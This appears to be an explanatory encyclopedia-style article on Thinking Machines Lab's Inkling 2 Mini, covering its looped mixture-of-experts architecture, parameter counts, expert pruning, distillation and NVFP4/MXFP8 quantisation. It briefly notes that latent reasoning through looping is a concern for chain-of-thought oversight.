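# Inkling 2 Mini, Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight looped model for laptops

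## The release and the terms needed to follow it

Inkling 2 Mini is a language model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November 2026. It takes text and images and returns text. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop without an internet connection. The company aims it mainly at programming and other long tasks that involve tools such as web search. Unusually, the model runs the middle part of its network three times for every word or piece of a word, which gives it more computation per word without a larger network to store.

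*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines, 2026) also announced a research version that lets users change how many times the middle part runs. The company used this version in its own experiments on the effects of looping, because running one model at several depths makes for a cleaner comparison.

Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. Its download page for the Mini, *inkling-2-mini*, lists four uses: coding, finance tasks, design work that depends on visual reasoning, and computer use, which means operating a desktop by clicking and typing. According to TrustList's summary, *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's model card adds chat and retrieval systems, in which a model answers from a collection of documents.

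### Thinking Machines Lab and Tinker

Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The company raised $2 billion that year at a $12 billion valuation, a record for a seed round, when it had no model or product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. The chip maker Nvidia was among the investors.

Axios describes Thinking Machines Lab's strategy as a bet that businesses would rather have a model they can adapt than the smartest one on the market. Mira Murati's company does not try to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on general ability. The bet stems from an early complaint by the company, quoted in Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, that AI systems remain "difficult for people to customize to their specific needs and values".

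Customers use Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on narrower material, such as an insurer's old claims letters. They pay by the amount of text processed. For the larger Inkling 2 Small, TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists training at $1.50 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) when the model works with up to 64,000 tokens at a time, and $3.00 at 256,000. Generating text costs $1.00 per million tokens. The company's researchers have studied at length a cheaper fine-tuning method called LoRA, which leaves the model's existing numbers unchanged and trains a small added set.

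Customers can pay to adapt Inkling 2 Mini on Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, or download the model and adapt it elsewhere.

### A prompt on its way through the model

Suppose a programmer has used Inkling 2 Mini to build a flight simulator, as the lab's researchers did on a MacBook Pro during a flight. The programmer then types, "The plane falls through the runway. Fix it."

The software first splits this request into **tokens**, the units a model reads and writes. The request has about ten tokens, including punctuation. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers. If the programmer attaches a screenshot, a separate image component converts it into the same kind of lists, and the model then processes images and words in the same way.

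**Parameters**, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to transform those lists. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards unless someone fine-tunes the model. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion of them.

The lists pass through a stack of 24 **layers**. Each layer consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. In the **attention** step, tokens exchange information: for each token, the layer computes how much weight to give the tokens up to that point, then adds in a blend of their numbers in those proportions. When the model processes "it" at the end of the request, attention can bring in material from "plane" and "runway". The feed-forward step then works on each token separately. In outline, for the token at position $t$:

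$$u_t = h_t + \text{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_t)$$

$$h_t' = u_t + \text{FeedForward}(u_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the token's list when it enters the layer, and $h_t'$ is the list when it leaves. Both steps add to the list rather than replace it, so information from early layers can survive to the end. Real designs have more parts. For example, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that every layer of the first Inkling model has short convolutions, which are small operations that blend each token with its near neighbours.

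An ordinary, "dense" model has one large feed-forward block per layer, and every token goes through all of it. Inkling 2 Mini is a **mixture-of-experts** model. It has 128 smaller blocks side by side, the experts, and each token goes through only eight. A small router scores the experts for the token, the layer runs the eight it selects, and the sum of their outputs, weighted by $g_i$, becomes the result:

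$$\text{FeedForward}(u) = \sum_{i \in \text{selected 8}} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

"Runway" and "Fix" may well go to different experts, and to different ones again in the next layer. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns an expert a subject such as aviation or Python, and any specialisation develops during training.

The **active parameters** are the distinct weights that the model uses for one token. The lab counts 3.4 billion for Inkling 2 Mini, out of 26.4 billion in total. Each token uses eight of every 128 experts, or one in sixteen, so the two totals imply that roughly 24.5 billion parameters are in the experts and about 1.9 billion are in parts that every token uses. The 3.4 billion figure includes each weight only once, but 12 of the 24 layers run three times. Each of the two extra runs reuses about a billion weights, which brings the count to 5.4 billion **weight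 activations per token**.

The memory the model needs depends on its total parameters, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token, so all of them must be in memory. The computation per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) estimates two arithmetic operations per active parameter. Inkling 2 Mini therefore does about 11 billion operations per token, counting looped parameters each time they are used. Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model of nearly the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, does about 54 billion.

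After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one, so a thousand-token reply requires running the model about a thousand times. The **context window** is the most text the model can take into account at once, including its own output. Inkling 2 Mini has a context window of up to a million tokens.

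Before giving the repaired code, the model writes out its reasoning, called its **chain of thought**. It might write that the game checks for collisions only ten times a second, and that a fast plane is already below the runway by the next check. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use the chain of thought as scratch paper. People can also read it when they want to know what the model is doing. Looping lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which the company itself raises as a concern for oversight.

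To repair the game, the model also needs access to the files. A **coding agent** is a model together with a program that gives it this access. The program sends the model the request, runs the commands the model outputs (such as opening a file, changing a line or running the game) and returns the results as more tokens. This repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the programmer steps in. The program and the model can come from different companies. For example, Ollama's page has one-line commands for running Inkling 2 Mini inside OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code.

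All of this can happen on the programmer's own machine because Inkling 2 Mini is an **open-weight model**, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters. With a closed model, the request and the game's code would travel to the owner's servers. Open weights and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence also let a company fine-tune the model on private data and keep the result on hardware it controls. Open weights do not show how the developer made the model. When the first Inkling came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that he found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation of its training data.

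### The Inkling family

Inkling 2 Mini is the fourth model in a line that began in July 2026.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | 4.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | 2.9% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 12.9% |

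The company trained the original Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In the last phase of training, it also used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Inkling-Small followed two weeks later. Its training had started after Inkling's, with a revised recipe, and it outperformed the larger model in reasoning and coding-agent work, though Inkling remained better in factual knowledge. Unlike Inkling 2 Mini, both accept audio.

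Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the first model of the second generation. The model was at first available only through Tinker, and Thinking Machines planned to release the weights after outside safety tests. It scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

The names are confusing, because Inkling 2 Small has more than 22 times as many parameters as Inkling 2 Mini. "Small" means small relative to the company's flagship. Inkling-Small was small compared with Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, but much larger than almost any model that runs at home. The label doesn't indicate a fixed size, since Inkling 2 Small is twice as large as Inkling-Small. "Mini" marks a different kind of product, a model for laptops. At four bits per parameter, Inkling 2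 Small's weights alone would take up nearly 300 gigabytes, and the MacBook in the flight demonstration had 48 gigabytes of memory.

The gap is much narrower in computation. Inkling 2 Small uses five times as many distinct weights per token as the Mini, but only about three times as many if each repeat of the Mini's layers is counted. The Mini probably uses a high share of its weights for each token partly because of how the company shrank it. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab removed two-thirds of the experts during training. Removing experts lowers the total number of weights, but a token that still goes through eight experts uses about as many weights as before.

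### Specification

Published descriptions of Inkling 2 Mini disagree about its active parameters, mostly because they count different things. The 5.4 billion figure, given on Ollama's page and in the "activated" column of the company's own comparison table, counts a weight each time it is used, including repeats from looping, while the 3.4 billion figure counts each distinct weight once. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a third figure of 3.1 billion distinct weights per text token. The image component, which text tokens don't use, may account for the difference between 3.4 and 3.1 billion. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide to running compressed copies of the model, lists that component as a separate file of 639 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, or about 0.3 billion parameters.

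The table lists the company's hardware requirements as reported by TrustList, except for the memory range for compressed copies, which comes from Unsloth. Processing images or long texts takes more memory than these minimums.

| Property | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.4 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.4 billion distinct weights; 5.4 billion weight activations per token |
| Layers | 24, of which the middle 12 run three times (48 layer runs per token) |
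| Experts | 128, with 8 in use for each token |
| Context window | Up to 1 million tokens |
| Inputs | Text and images |
| Outputs | Text |
| File size | About 20 GB |
| Number formats | Mostly 4-bit (NVFP4), with the last four layers in 8-bit (MXFP8) |
| Hardware | One Nvidia DGX Spark (a desktop AI computer), or an Apple-silicon machine with at least 32 GB of memory; 32 GB of video memory recommended on other graphics processors |
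| Compressed copies from Unsloth | About 9 to 24 GB of memory, depending on the degree of compression |

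## How the looped middle layers work

The 24 layers of Inkling 2 Mini form four blocks of six, according to Constantin. Each token goes through the first block once, the two middle blocks three times and the last block once. All three passes through the middle use the same weights.

To process the token "it" in the programmer's request to fix the flight simulator, the software looks up the token's list of numbers and feeds it into layer 1. By the end of layer 6, the list may also hold information from earlier tokens such as "plane" and "runway". Layers 7 to 18 add more. Inkling 2 Mini then feeds the output of layer 18 back into layer 7, whereas an ordinary 24-layer model would continue to layer 19. The list goes through the same twelve layers two more times, then through layers 19 to 24, and the model computes its probabilities for the next token.

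In pseudocode:

```
h = embedding(token)

for i in 1..6:              # first block, once
    h = layer[i](h)

for pass in 1..3:           # two middle blocks, three times
    for i in 7..18:
        h = layer[i](h)

for i in 19..24:            # last block, once
    h = layer[i](h)

probabilities = output(h)
```

Each call to `layer[i]` runs that layer's attention and feed-forward steps. Unsloth numbers the looped layers 6 to 17 because it counts from zero.

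The same computation fits on one line if $P$ stands for the first six layers, $F$ for the middle twelve and $C$ for the last six:

$$h_{\text{out}} = C(F(F(F(P(h_{\text{in}})))))$$

The cloud company Together AI calls these three parts the prelude, the recurrent block and the coda. For $k$ passes through the middle, the number of layer runs per token is:

$$6 + 12k + 6 = 12 + 12k$$

With three passes, each token goes through 48 layers, counting repeats. The much larger Inkling 2 Small also has 48 layers, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, but all of them are distinct.

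Running the same layers again can improve a result, much as repeating one arithmetic rule can improve a guess. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replace it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is correct to five digits. The rule stays the same, but each round starts from a better number. A transformer's passes aren't guaranteed to converge on an answer like this, so training has to find weights that make the later passes useful.

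Training adjusts the looped weights in response to all the passes at once. As Raschka explains, the corrections flow backward through every repetition. The weights of layer 7 must therefore suit lists from both layer 6 and layer 18. Some designs make this easier with an extra step between passes. In Dory1.0, a four-billion-parameter looped model, the software adds the output of the first layers back in before each pass and rescales the result, so that the original input doesn't fade. Raschka describes this step for Dory1.0 but not for Inkling 2 Mini, so the pseudocode above leaves it out.

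### Where the 5.4 billion comes from

The lab's two figures for weights per token are enough to work out how much of the model is in the loop. Let $M$ be the active weights in the looped layers and $R$ the active weights everywhere else. Counting each weight once gives 3.4 billion, and counting the looped ones three times gives 5.4 billion:

$$R + M = 3.4 \text{ billion}$$

$$R + 3M = 5.4 \text{ billion}$$

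Subtracting the first line from the second leaves $2M = 2.0$ billion, so $M$ is 1.0 billion and $R$ is 2.4 billion. This matches TrustList's summary of the model card, in which each extra pass adds about one billion effective active parameters.

| Passes | Layer runs per token | Weight activations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.4 billion |
| 2 | 36 | 4.4 billion |
| 3 (Inkling 2 Mini) | 48 | 5.4 billion |

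Going from one pass to three doubles the number of layer runs but raises the weight activations by only 59%, because $R$ is large. If the twelve unlooped layers are the same size as the looped ones, they account for about 1.0 billion of $R$, and the remaining 1.4 billion or so must be outside the layers. The image component makes up about 0.3 billion of that, and most of the rest is probably in the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists) and the output step that turns lists back into token probabilities. Unsloth confirms that the 5.4 billion figure includes the embeddings.

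Artificial Analysis's figure of 3.1 billion distinct weights, which probably leaves out the image component, doesn't work in these equations. Using it with 5.4 billion would put 1.15 billion active weights in the loop, more than the model card's figure.

Looping saves much more storage than one would expect from these numbers, because each layer stores 128 experts but uses eight at a time. The experts contain about 24.5 billion parameters across 24 layers, or roughly a billion per layer. A model with 48 distinct layers of the same build would need 24 more layers, bringing its total to about 51 billion parameters. It would do about as much computation per token as Inkling 2 Mini but take nearly twice the memory.

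Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes the loop as a trick that makes the model work as if it had more parameters. That is fair for depth and computation, but the loop adds no room to store facts and skills. The 51-billion-parameter model would still have an advantage because it could store different facts and skills in each of its 48 layers.

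The 5.4 billion figure also leaves out the extra work attention does as the text gets longer. This work uses no additional weights, but the looped layers repeat it on every pass.

### What changes between passes

The weights stay the same from pass to pass, while everything the model computes from the token's list can change.

A looped layer can use different experts on each pass. The router in layer 10, for example, scores all 128 experts by applying its fixed weights to the list of numbers it receives for a token. That list is different on the second pass, so the router may pick a different eight experts. Over three passes, a token could use up to 24 experts in one looped layer, unless the lab made the router keep its first choice.

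The figure of 3.4 billion distinct weights is a minimum, because it counts only eight experts per layer. Those experts account for about 1.5 billion of the weights, half of that in the looped layers. If the second and third passes each used eight completely new experts in every looped layer, they would add another 1.5 billion, for a total of about 4.9 billion distinct weights. The number of weight activations would remain 5.4 billion, because each pass would still run eight experts per layer.

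The attention data also changes. In an attention step, the layer computes three shorter lists from each token's list, called the query, key and value. The more closely the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the blend. The software saves the keys and values in the **KV cache** so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

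A token's list has changed by the time it enters layer 7 again, so its key and value there change too. Raschka shows the effect with Nanbeige 4.2 3B, a small open-weight model that runs all 22 of its layers twice. Its 1st and 23rd layer runs share layer 1's weights, but each needs its own entries in the cache. Looping therefore reduces the memory needed for weights but not for the cache.

The Nanbeige researchers tried to avoid this by sharing one cache between the two passes. That halved the cache but made the model perform worse, so they released the version with separate caches. ByteDance's looped model Ouro performed almost as well when it used only the last pass's cache while generating text. By Raschka's reasoning, Inkling 2 Mini needs 48 sets of keys and values per token, twice as many as an unlooped 24-layer model, unless its software uses a similar shortcut.

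Separate entries also help information move between tokens. On the second pass, attention for "it" can draw on the list for "runway" from the end of the first pass, which may already contain something about a plane falling through the runway. The token "it" can then pick up the whole event from one place. This happens between the layers of any transformer, and the loop adds 24 more layer runs in which it can happen.

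In theory, loops should also help with questions that take several steps. To answer "Where was the author of *Dracula* born?" without writing anything down first, a model has to look up the author, Bram Stoker, and then his birthplace, Dublin. In an ordinary transformer, the layers that supply the birthplace must come after the layers that supply the author. Another question may need the same facts in a different order, so the model may have to store many facts more than once, at different depths. In a looped model, one copy of each fact can be enough, because the token goes through the same layers again.

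*Towards Smaller Language Models via Layer Looping* (Eyuboglu et al., 2024) proves a precise version of this for a transformer that combines looping with a mixture of experts. To memorise a network of $T$ facts and answer questions that take $q$ lookups, such a model needs only a number of parameters proportional to $T$, however large $q$ is. The best known construction for a standard transformer needs a number proportional to $q \times T$. In experiments on artificial facts, the looped models reliably answered four-lookup questions about networks nine times larger than those that standard models with the same number of parameters could handle.

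The theory is incomplete because nobody has shown that a standard transformer can't do better than the best known construction. Artificial facts are also tidier than the knowledge in a real model. Still, the result gives a specific reason why looping and experts might work well together. Experts add storage with little extra compute, and the loop lets the model use the same storage again.

### The attention design

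The first Inkling used an unusual form of attention, and at least part of it carried over to the second generation. In most of the first model's layers, a token can attend only to a short stretch of text just before it. These local layers save computation and memory. Every sixth layer is global and covers the whole text so far, as does the final layer (Hugging Face, *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, 2026).

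According to Raschka, the local stretch is 512 tokens. Layers also save memory by letting several queries share one key and value. In local layers, 64 sets of queries share 16 sets of keys and values. In global layers, which must keep entries for the entire text, the 64 sets of queries share only eight.

Inkling also has its own method for representing word order. Many models use a technique called RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. Inkling instead adds a learned term to the attention score between a token at position $t$ and an earlier one at position $s$:

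$$\text{score}(t, s) = \text{match}(q_t, k_s) + \text{bias}(r_t,\, t - s)$$

Here $r_t$ is a fourth list that the layer computes from the current token, alongside the query, key and value. It lets the effect of distance vary from token to token. For instance, a closing bracket might favour nearby tokens more strongly than a function name would. In global layers this term covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens. The model can still attend to earlier tokens, but it gets no explicit signal of how far back they are.

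According to RigBase, the lab's model card for Inkling 2 Small lists "hybrid local/global attention", so the new family still mixes short-range (local) and full-range (global) layers. Inkling 2 Mini's six-layer blocks suggest that it uses the same mix, since each block has exactly enough layers for five local ones and one global one. If each block follows that pattern, the looped part contains two global layers, and eight of a token's 48 layer runs are global. The window size and the form of the position term may have changed since the first Inkling.

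### The comparison with an unlooped version

A developer can use extra computation in simpler ways than looping, such as using more weights for each token or letting the model write a longer chain of thought. The lab therefore compared Inkling 2 Mini's design with a version without loops. According to Constantin, removing the loops lowered the training cost by 7.5%. But the unlooped version needed 2.4 times as much compute when running to perform as well as the looped one.

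The run-time figure is the compute at which one version matched the other's performance. Constantin doesn't name the tests on which they matched, or say whether they had the same number of parameters, the same training text or answers of the same length, so the figures could describe two quite different experiments.

The unlooped version may have been the same 24 layers with a single pass. It would then use 3.4 billion weights per token instead of 5.4 billion. To end up with 2.4 times the compute of the looped version, it would have to write about 3.8 times as many tokens:

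$$\frac{2.4 \times 5.4}{3.4} \approx 3.8$$

On this reading, two extra passes through the middle layers replace a great deal of written reasoning, but the 7.5% training figure is hard to reconcile with it. The compute needed to train on a token is roughly proportional to the weights the model uses for it, and each pass through a looped layer takes about as much compute as a separate layer would. A single-pass version should therefore have taken 37% less compute to train on the same text. The 7.5% figure would fit if the lab turned on the loop only for about the last seventh of the training text.

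Alternatively, the unlooped version may have used more weights per token. If its answers were the same length, 2.4 times the compute would mean about 13 billion weights per token. Such a model could take 7.5% less compute to train than the looped one if it reached the same performance with less than 40% as much text. This is plausible, because larger models tend to learn more from each token. The loop would then reduce the compute needed to run the model in exchange for slightly more training compute, and it would not affect how much reasoning the model writes down.

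Under both readings, looping pays off quickly for a model that people actually use. Let $T$ be the looped version's training compute and $S$ the total compute that people spend running it. The looped version needs less compute overall when

$$T + S < 0.925\,T + 2.4\,S$$

which works out to $S > 0.054\,T$. In other words, the extra training has paid for itself once people have spent about 5% as much compute on running the model as the lab spent on training it. The costs and savings go to different parties, though. Thinking Machines Lab pays for the training, while people who download the model get the saving, in shorter waits and longer battery life.

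*Part I*, by the research group IFM, compares looped and unlooped mixture-of-experts models trained on the same data, with equal compute for both training and running. The looped models needed less memory, which is the most important advantage on a laptop because memory is usually the first limit.

### Earlier looped transformers

Reusing weights is older than the transformer. Recurrent neural networks, once the standard choice for processing text, apply the same weights to each word in turn and carry a summary forward to the next. Raschka points out that a recurrent network repeats its weights along the text, while a looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly to each token and still uses attention to move information between tokens.

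The **Universal Transformer** brought the idea to transformers in 2018 by running a single layer repeatedly. In one version, the number of repetitions varied by token. After each repetition, a small trained function produced a halting probability for the token, and the token stopped once the sum of these probabilities exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25, for example, a token would stop after its third repetition. Easy tokens could stop sooner, and no token could exceed a maximum number of repetitions.

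**Huginn**, a recurrent-depth model from 2025, came out of research on letting a model reason for longer. Its developers trained it with a varying number of passes so that users could choose more passes for harder problems. The additional reasoning took place inside the network, so Huginn could learn from ordinary text. The usual approach, training a model to write a chain of thought, requires long worked examples.

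Later in 2025, **Mixture-of-Recursions** used a small router, much like the one that selects experts, to set how many passes each token gets. In one version, the router selects at each pass which tokens continue. In another, it assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start. The number depends on context, so the same word may get one pass in one sentence and three in another. Tokens that stop early also need fewer entries in the KV cache.

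At the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, an ordinary transformer did best. With larger models, Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better, especially when the training budget was small. At the largest budget, several of the designs performed almost equally well. Raschka concludes that looping can improve quality at a fixed compute budget if the model is large enough. He adds that testing only the smallest model would have led to the opposite conclusion.

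**Nanbeige 4.2 3B**, from July 2026, omits the halting and routing and runs every token through all 22 layers exactly twice. Its researchers found that further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. They also found that training with the loop from the start worked better than converting an ordinary model after training.

Raschka's layer counts show how Inkling 2 Mini compares with other recent designs that use a fixed or preset number of passes:

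| Model | Distinct layers | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | All 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Dory1.0 4B | 36 | Middle 20 | 2 (adjustable) | 56 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | Middle 28 | 2 | 106 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | Middle 12 | 3 | 48 |

Like Nanbeige, Inkling 2 Mini keeps the loop simple by giving every token the same number of passes, whether it is a comma or a difficult word in a proof. This wastes some computation on easy tokens, but it makes the work per token predictable and avoids the bookkeeping needed when tokens stop at different depths.

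Unlike Nanbeige, Inkling 2 Mini loops only its middle layers, so each extra pass takes less compute. Embeddings and the output step hold about a quarter of Nanbeige's three billion parameters, so a third pass would raise its weight activations per token from roughly 5.3 billion to 7.5 billion, or 43%. For Inkling 2 Mini, the increase is 23%. This may help explain why Nanbeige's team stopped at two passes and Inkling's at three. The best number of passes also depends on the training budget. Together AI's researchers found that developers get the most from their compute by increasing looping and training data together.

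Inkling 2 Mini does almost the same amount of computation per token as estimated for Nanbeige, but its experts give it nearly nine times as many stored weights to choose from.

### Whether it is among the first

Thinking Machines describes Inkling 2 Mini and its variable-loop companion as "some of the first models with looped architecture available to researchers", which is only loosely true. Nanbeige 4.2 3B came out four months earlier, and ByteDance's Ouro had been available since late 2025. An adjustable number of passes isn't new either, since Huginn and Dory1.0 both allow it.

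Unsloth calls Inkling 2 Mini "the first powerful open model" to use a variant of looping, though whether that is true depends largely on what counts as powerful. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, far more than Nanbeige 4.2, Ouro and Dory1.0, which have between 2.6 and 4 billion. But GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also loops its middle layers and has more than three times as many distinct layers as Inkling 2 Mini. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping too.

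Researchers had combined a loop with a mixture of experts before Inkling 2 Mini, including Eyuboglu and colleagues in their 2024 work on artificial facts. Inkling 2 Mini uses the same combination, and people can download it and use it for everyday programming on a laptop.

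## How the model was made small enough for a laptop

Inkling 2 Mini started out about three times as large as it is now. At the 16 bits per weight that developers commonly use for training, the original would have taken up around 150 gigabytes. The finished file takes up about 20. Thinking Machines Lab reduced the size by deleting most of the model's experts partway through training and by training most of the weights in a format that needs only 4.5 bits each.

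### Removing two-thirds of the experts

The two-thirds cut that Constantin reported left 128 experts in each layer, so each layer must have had about 384 before. The remaining experts contain roughly 24.5 billion parameters, so the full set would have had about 73.5 billion, and the whole model about 75 billion. Inkling 2 Small also has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, according to RigBase, so the lab may have reused that layout. But the Mini can't simply be a cut-down Inkling 2 Small, because removing two-thirds of that model's experts would still leave about 200 billion parameters.

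Training extra experts and deleting them later adds hardly any arithmetic, because each token still uses only eight. The extra experts mainly take up memory and network capacity in the data centre, where the lab has plenty of both. The larger model probably learns more from the same text, and the lab is betting that enough of this advantage survives the deletion.

Developers have several standard ways to choose which experts to delete, and the lab may have used any of them. The simplest is to run the model on sample text and count how often the router selects each expert. This can be misleading, because a rarely used expert may matter a great deal when the router does select it. A better score multiplies the weight $g_i$ that the router gives an expert by the size of the expert's output, and averages the result over all $N$ tokens in the sample:

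$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{tokens sent to } i} g_i(t)\, \lVert E_i(u_t) \rVert$$

Suppose expert A handles 10% of tokens, with an average router weight of 0.05 and an average output size of 2. Expert B handles only 2% of tokens, with an average weight of 0.4 and an average output size of 5. If the averages can simply be multiplied, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.04, so A should be removed before B. Ranking the experts by token count alone would reverse that order.

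The sample text matters as much as the formula. If the text is mostly code, experts useful for poetry will score badly and be removed. In a looped model, the score should also cover all three passes, because an expert that does little on the first pass could be important on the third.

Deleting experts makes the model worse in two ways. The model loses any facts or skills stored only in those experts. The router also has to send many tokens to lower-ranked experts, so later layers receive combinations of outputs that did not occur in training. In the looped layers, this happens on every pass.

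*inkling tiny preview*, a model card on Hugging Face, describes a far more drastic cut. The developer deleted about 97% of the experts that the router chooses from in Inkling-Small, leaving roughly eight of 256 per layer, and briefly retrained the model on a small sample of web text. The result still writes fluent English, but it completes "The three primary colors are" with red, white and black. Even a short retraining can restore grammar because it comes up in almost every sentence, but most facts are too rare to appear in a small sample of text.

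### Retraining on a trillion tokens

The lab calls its two steps "pruning and healing". In the healing step, it retrained the smaller model on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model, according to Constantin. This is a form of **distillation**, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from the output of a larger one (the teacher).

Distillation has two main forms. The student can train on text the teacher wrote, or it can train to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Constantin's wording fits the first form better but doesn't rule out the second.

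The second form gives the student more to learn from. Take the words "The plane fell through the". Ordinary text supplies one continuation, perhaps "runway". A teacher might give "runway" a probability of 0.6, "ground" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1, which also tells the student that the other two words are reasonable. The usual measure of the gap between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's $q$ is

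$$L = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the student gives the three words 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, then $L$ is about 0.28. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

During healing, the router learns to distribute tokens among the remaining experts, and those experts adapt to their new share. Each one handles three times as many tokens as before, on average, because the router now chooses eight experts per token from 128 instead of 384. Healing can't recover everything that was lost, because the model has about 49 billion fewer parameters in which to store it.

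The lab used a trillion tokens to heal the model, which is a lot for a repair. Hugging Face's *Trinity-Mini-NVFP4* describes a model of nearly the same shape, with 26 billion parameters and eight of 128 experts in use, whose developers used about ten times as many tokens, 10 trillion, for its entire training.

Training the student takes about six operations per weight activation for each token: two to run the model forward and four to work out the corrections. With 5.4 billion weight activations, a trillion tokens comes to about $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the teacher had 17 billion active parameters, like Inkling 2 Small, running it once over the same tokens would take about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$, or about half of the total compute. Having the teacher write the text would probably be slower than running it over existing text, because it must produce each token before it can start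 on the next.

### NVFP4 and MXFP8

Pruning reduces the number of weights. The rest of the saving comes from **quantisation**, storing each weight in fewer bits. Fewer bits can represent fewer values, so most weights are rounded to the nearest available one.

**NVFP4** is a 4-bit format from Nvidia. One bit holds the sign, two hold an exponent and one holds a fraction. The possible values are

$$0,\; 0.5,\; 1,\; 1.5,\; 2,\; 3,\; 4,\; 6$$

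and their negatives. Real weights are often much smaller than 0.5, so every block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a **scale factor**, an 8-bit number by which the software multiplies all of them. There is also one 32-bit scale for each whole weight matrix, which adds almost nothing to the size.

**MXFP8** uses 8 bits per number and larger blocks, in which 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor that is always a power of two. BF16 is the ordinary 16-bit format. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the average sizes, including scale factors, and the peak speeds on the Nvidia GB300 chips the lab trains on.

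| Format | Bits per number | Block size | Average bits with scale factors | Peak speed on a GB300 (quadrillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 4 | 16 | (4 × 16 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 | 15 |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 32 | (8 × 32 + 8) ÷ 32 = 8.25 | 5 |
| BF16 | 16 | None | 16 | 2.5 |

The table below shows how four weights from one block (0.060, −0.032, 0.017 and 0.004) are rounded. The largest value in NVFP4 is 6, so a scale factor of 0.01 lets the largest weight fit exactly. The fourth column shows each weight after dividing by 0.01, rounding to the nearest allowed value and multiplying by 0.01 again. The last column shows the same weights in MXFP8.

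| Weight | Divided by 0.01 | Nearest NVFP4 value | Weight in NVFP4 | Weight in MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.060 | 0.0586 |
| −0.032 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.030 | −0.0313 |
| 0.017 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.0176 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0039 |

The smallest weight is off by 25% in NVFP4, while none of the MXFP8 errors reaches 4%.

Small blocks limit the rounding error caused by unusually large weights. If the first weight were 0.600 instead of 0.060, the scale factor would have to be 0.1. The second weight would then round to −0.05 and the last two to zero. In NVFP4, one such outlier can affect at most 15 other weights.

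Thinking Machines used MXFP8 for the last four layers of Inkling 2 Mini. Developers often keep the final layers at higher precision because few layers remain to correct an error there before the model chooses the next token. The looped layers are all in NVFP4, so the same rounding errors affect each token three times.

### Training in 4 bits or converting afterwards

Most developers who want a 4-bit model train it at higher precision and round the weights afterward. Because training doesn't account for the rounding, the resulting errors may make the model worse. Developers can reduce the harm through calibration, which means running sample text through the model to choose better scale factors.

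Thinking Machines trained most of the Mini's weights in NVFP4 from the start. The Mini's recipe was probably similar to the one the lab has described for Inkling 2 Small. In that recipe, the expert layers compute in NVFP4 during the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, so the prediction error already includes the effect of rounding. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, uses the more precise MXFP8.

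Training changes weights by tiny amounts, which rounding would erase if the model stored only 4-bit numbers. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise master copy and round from it at every step. Suppose an update moves a weight in the master copy from −0.032 to −0.0322. The new value still rounds to −0.030, so the forward pass uses the same number as before. After 16 such updates, the master copy reaches −0.0352, and the rounded weight jumps to −0.040. Training continues with the new value and can adjust other weights to compensate.

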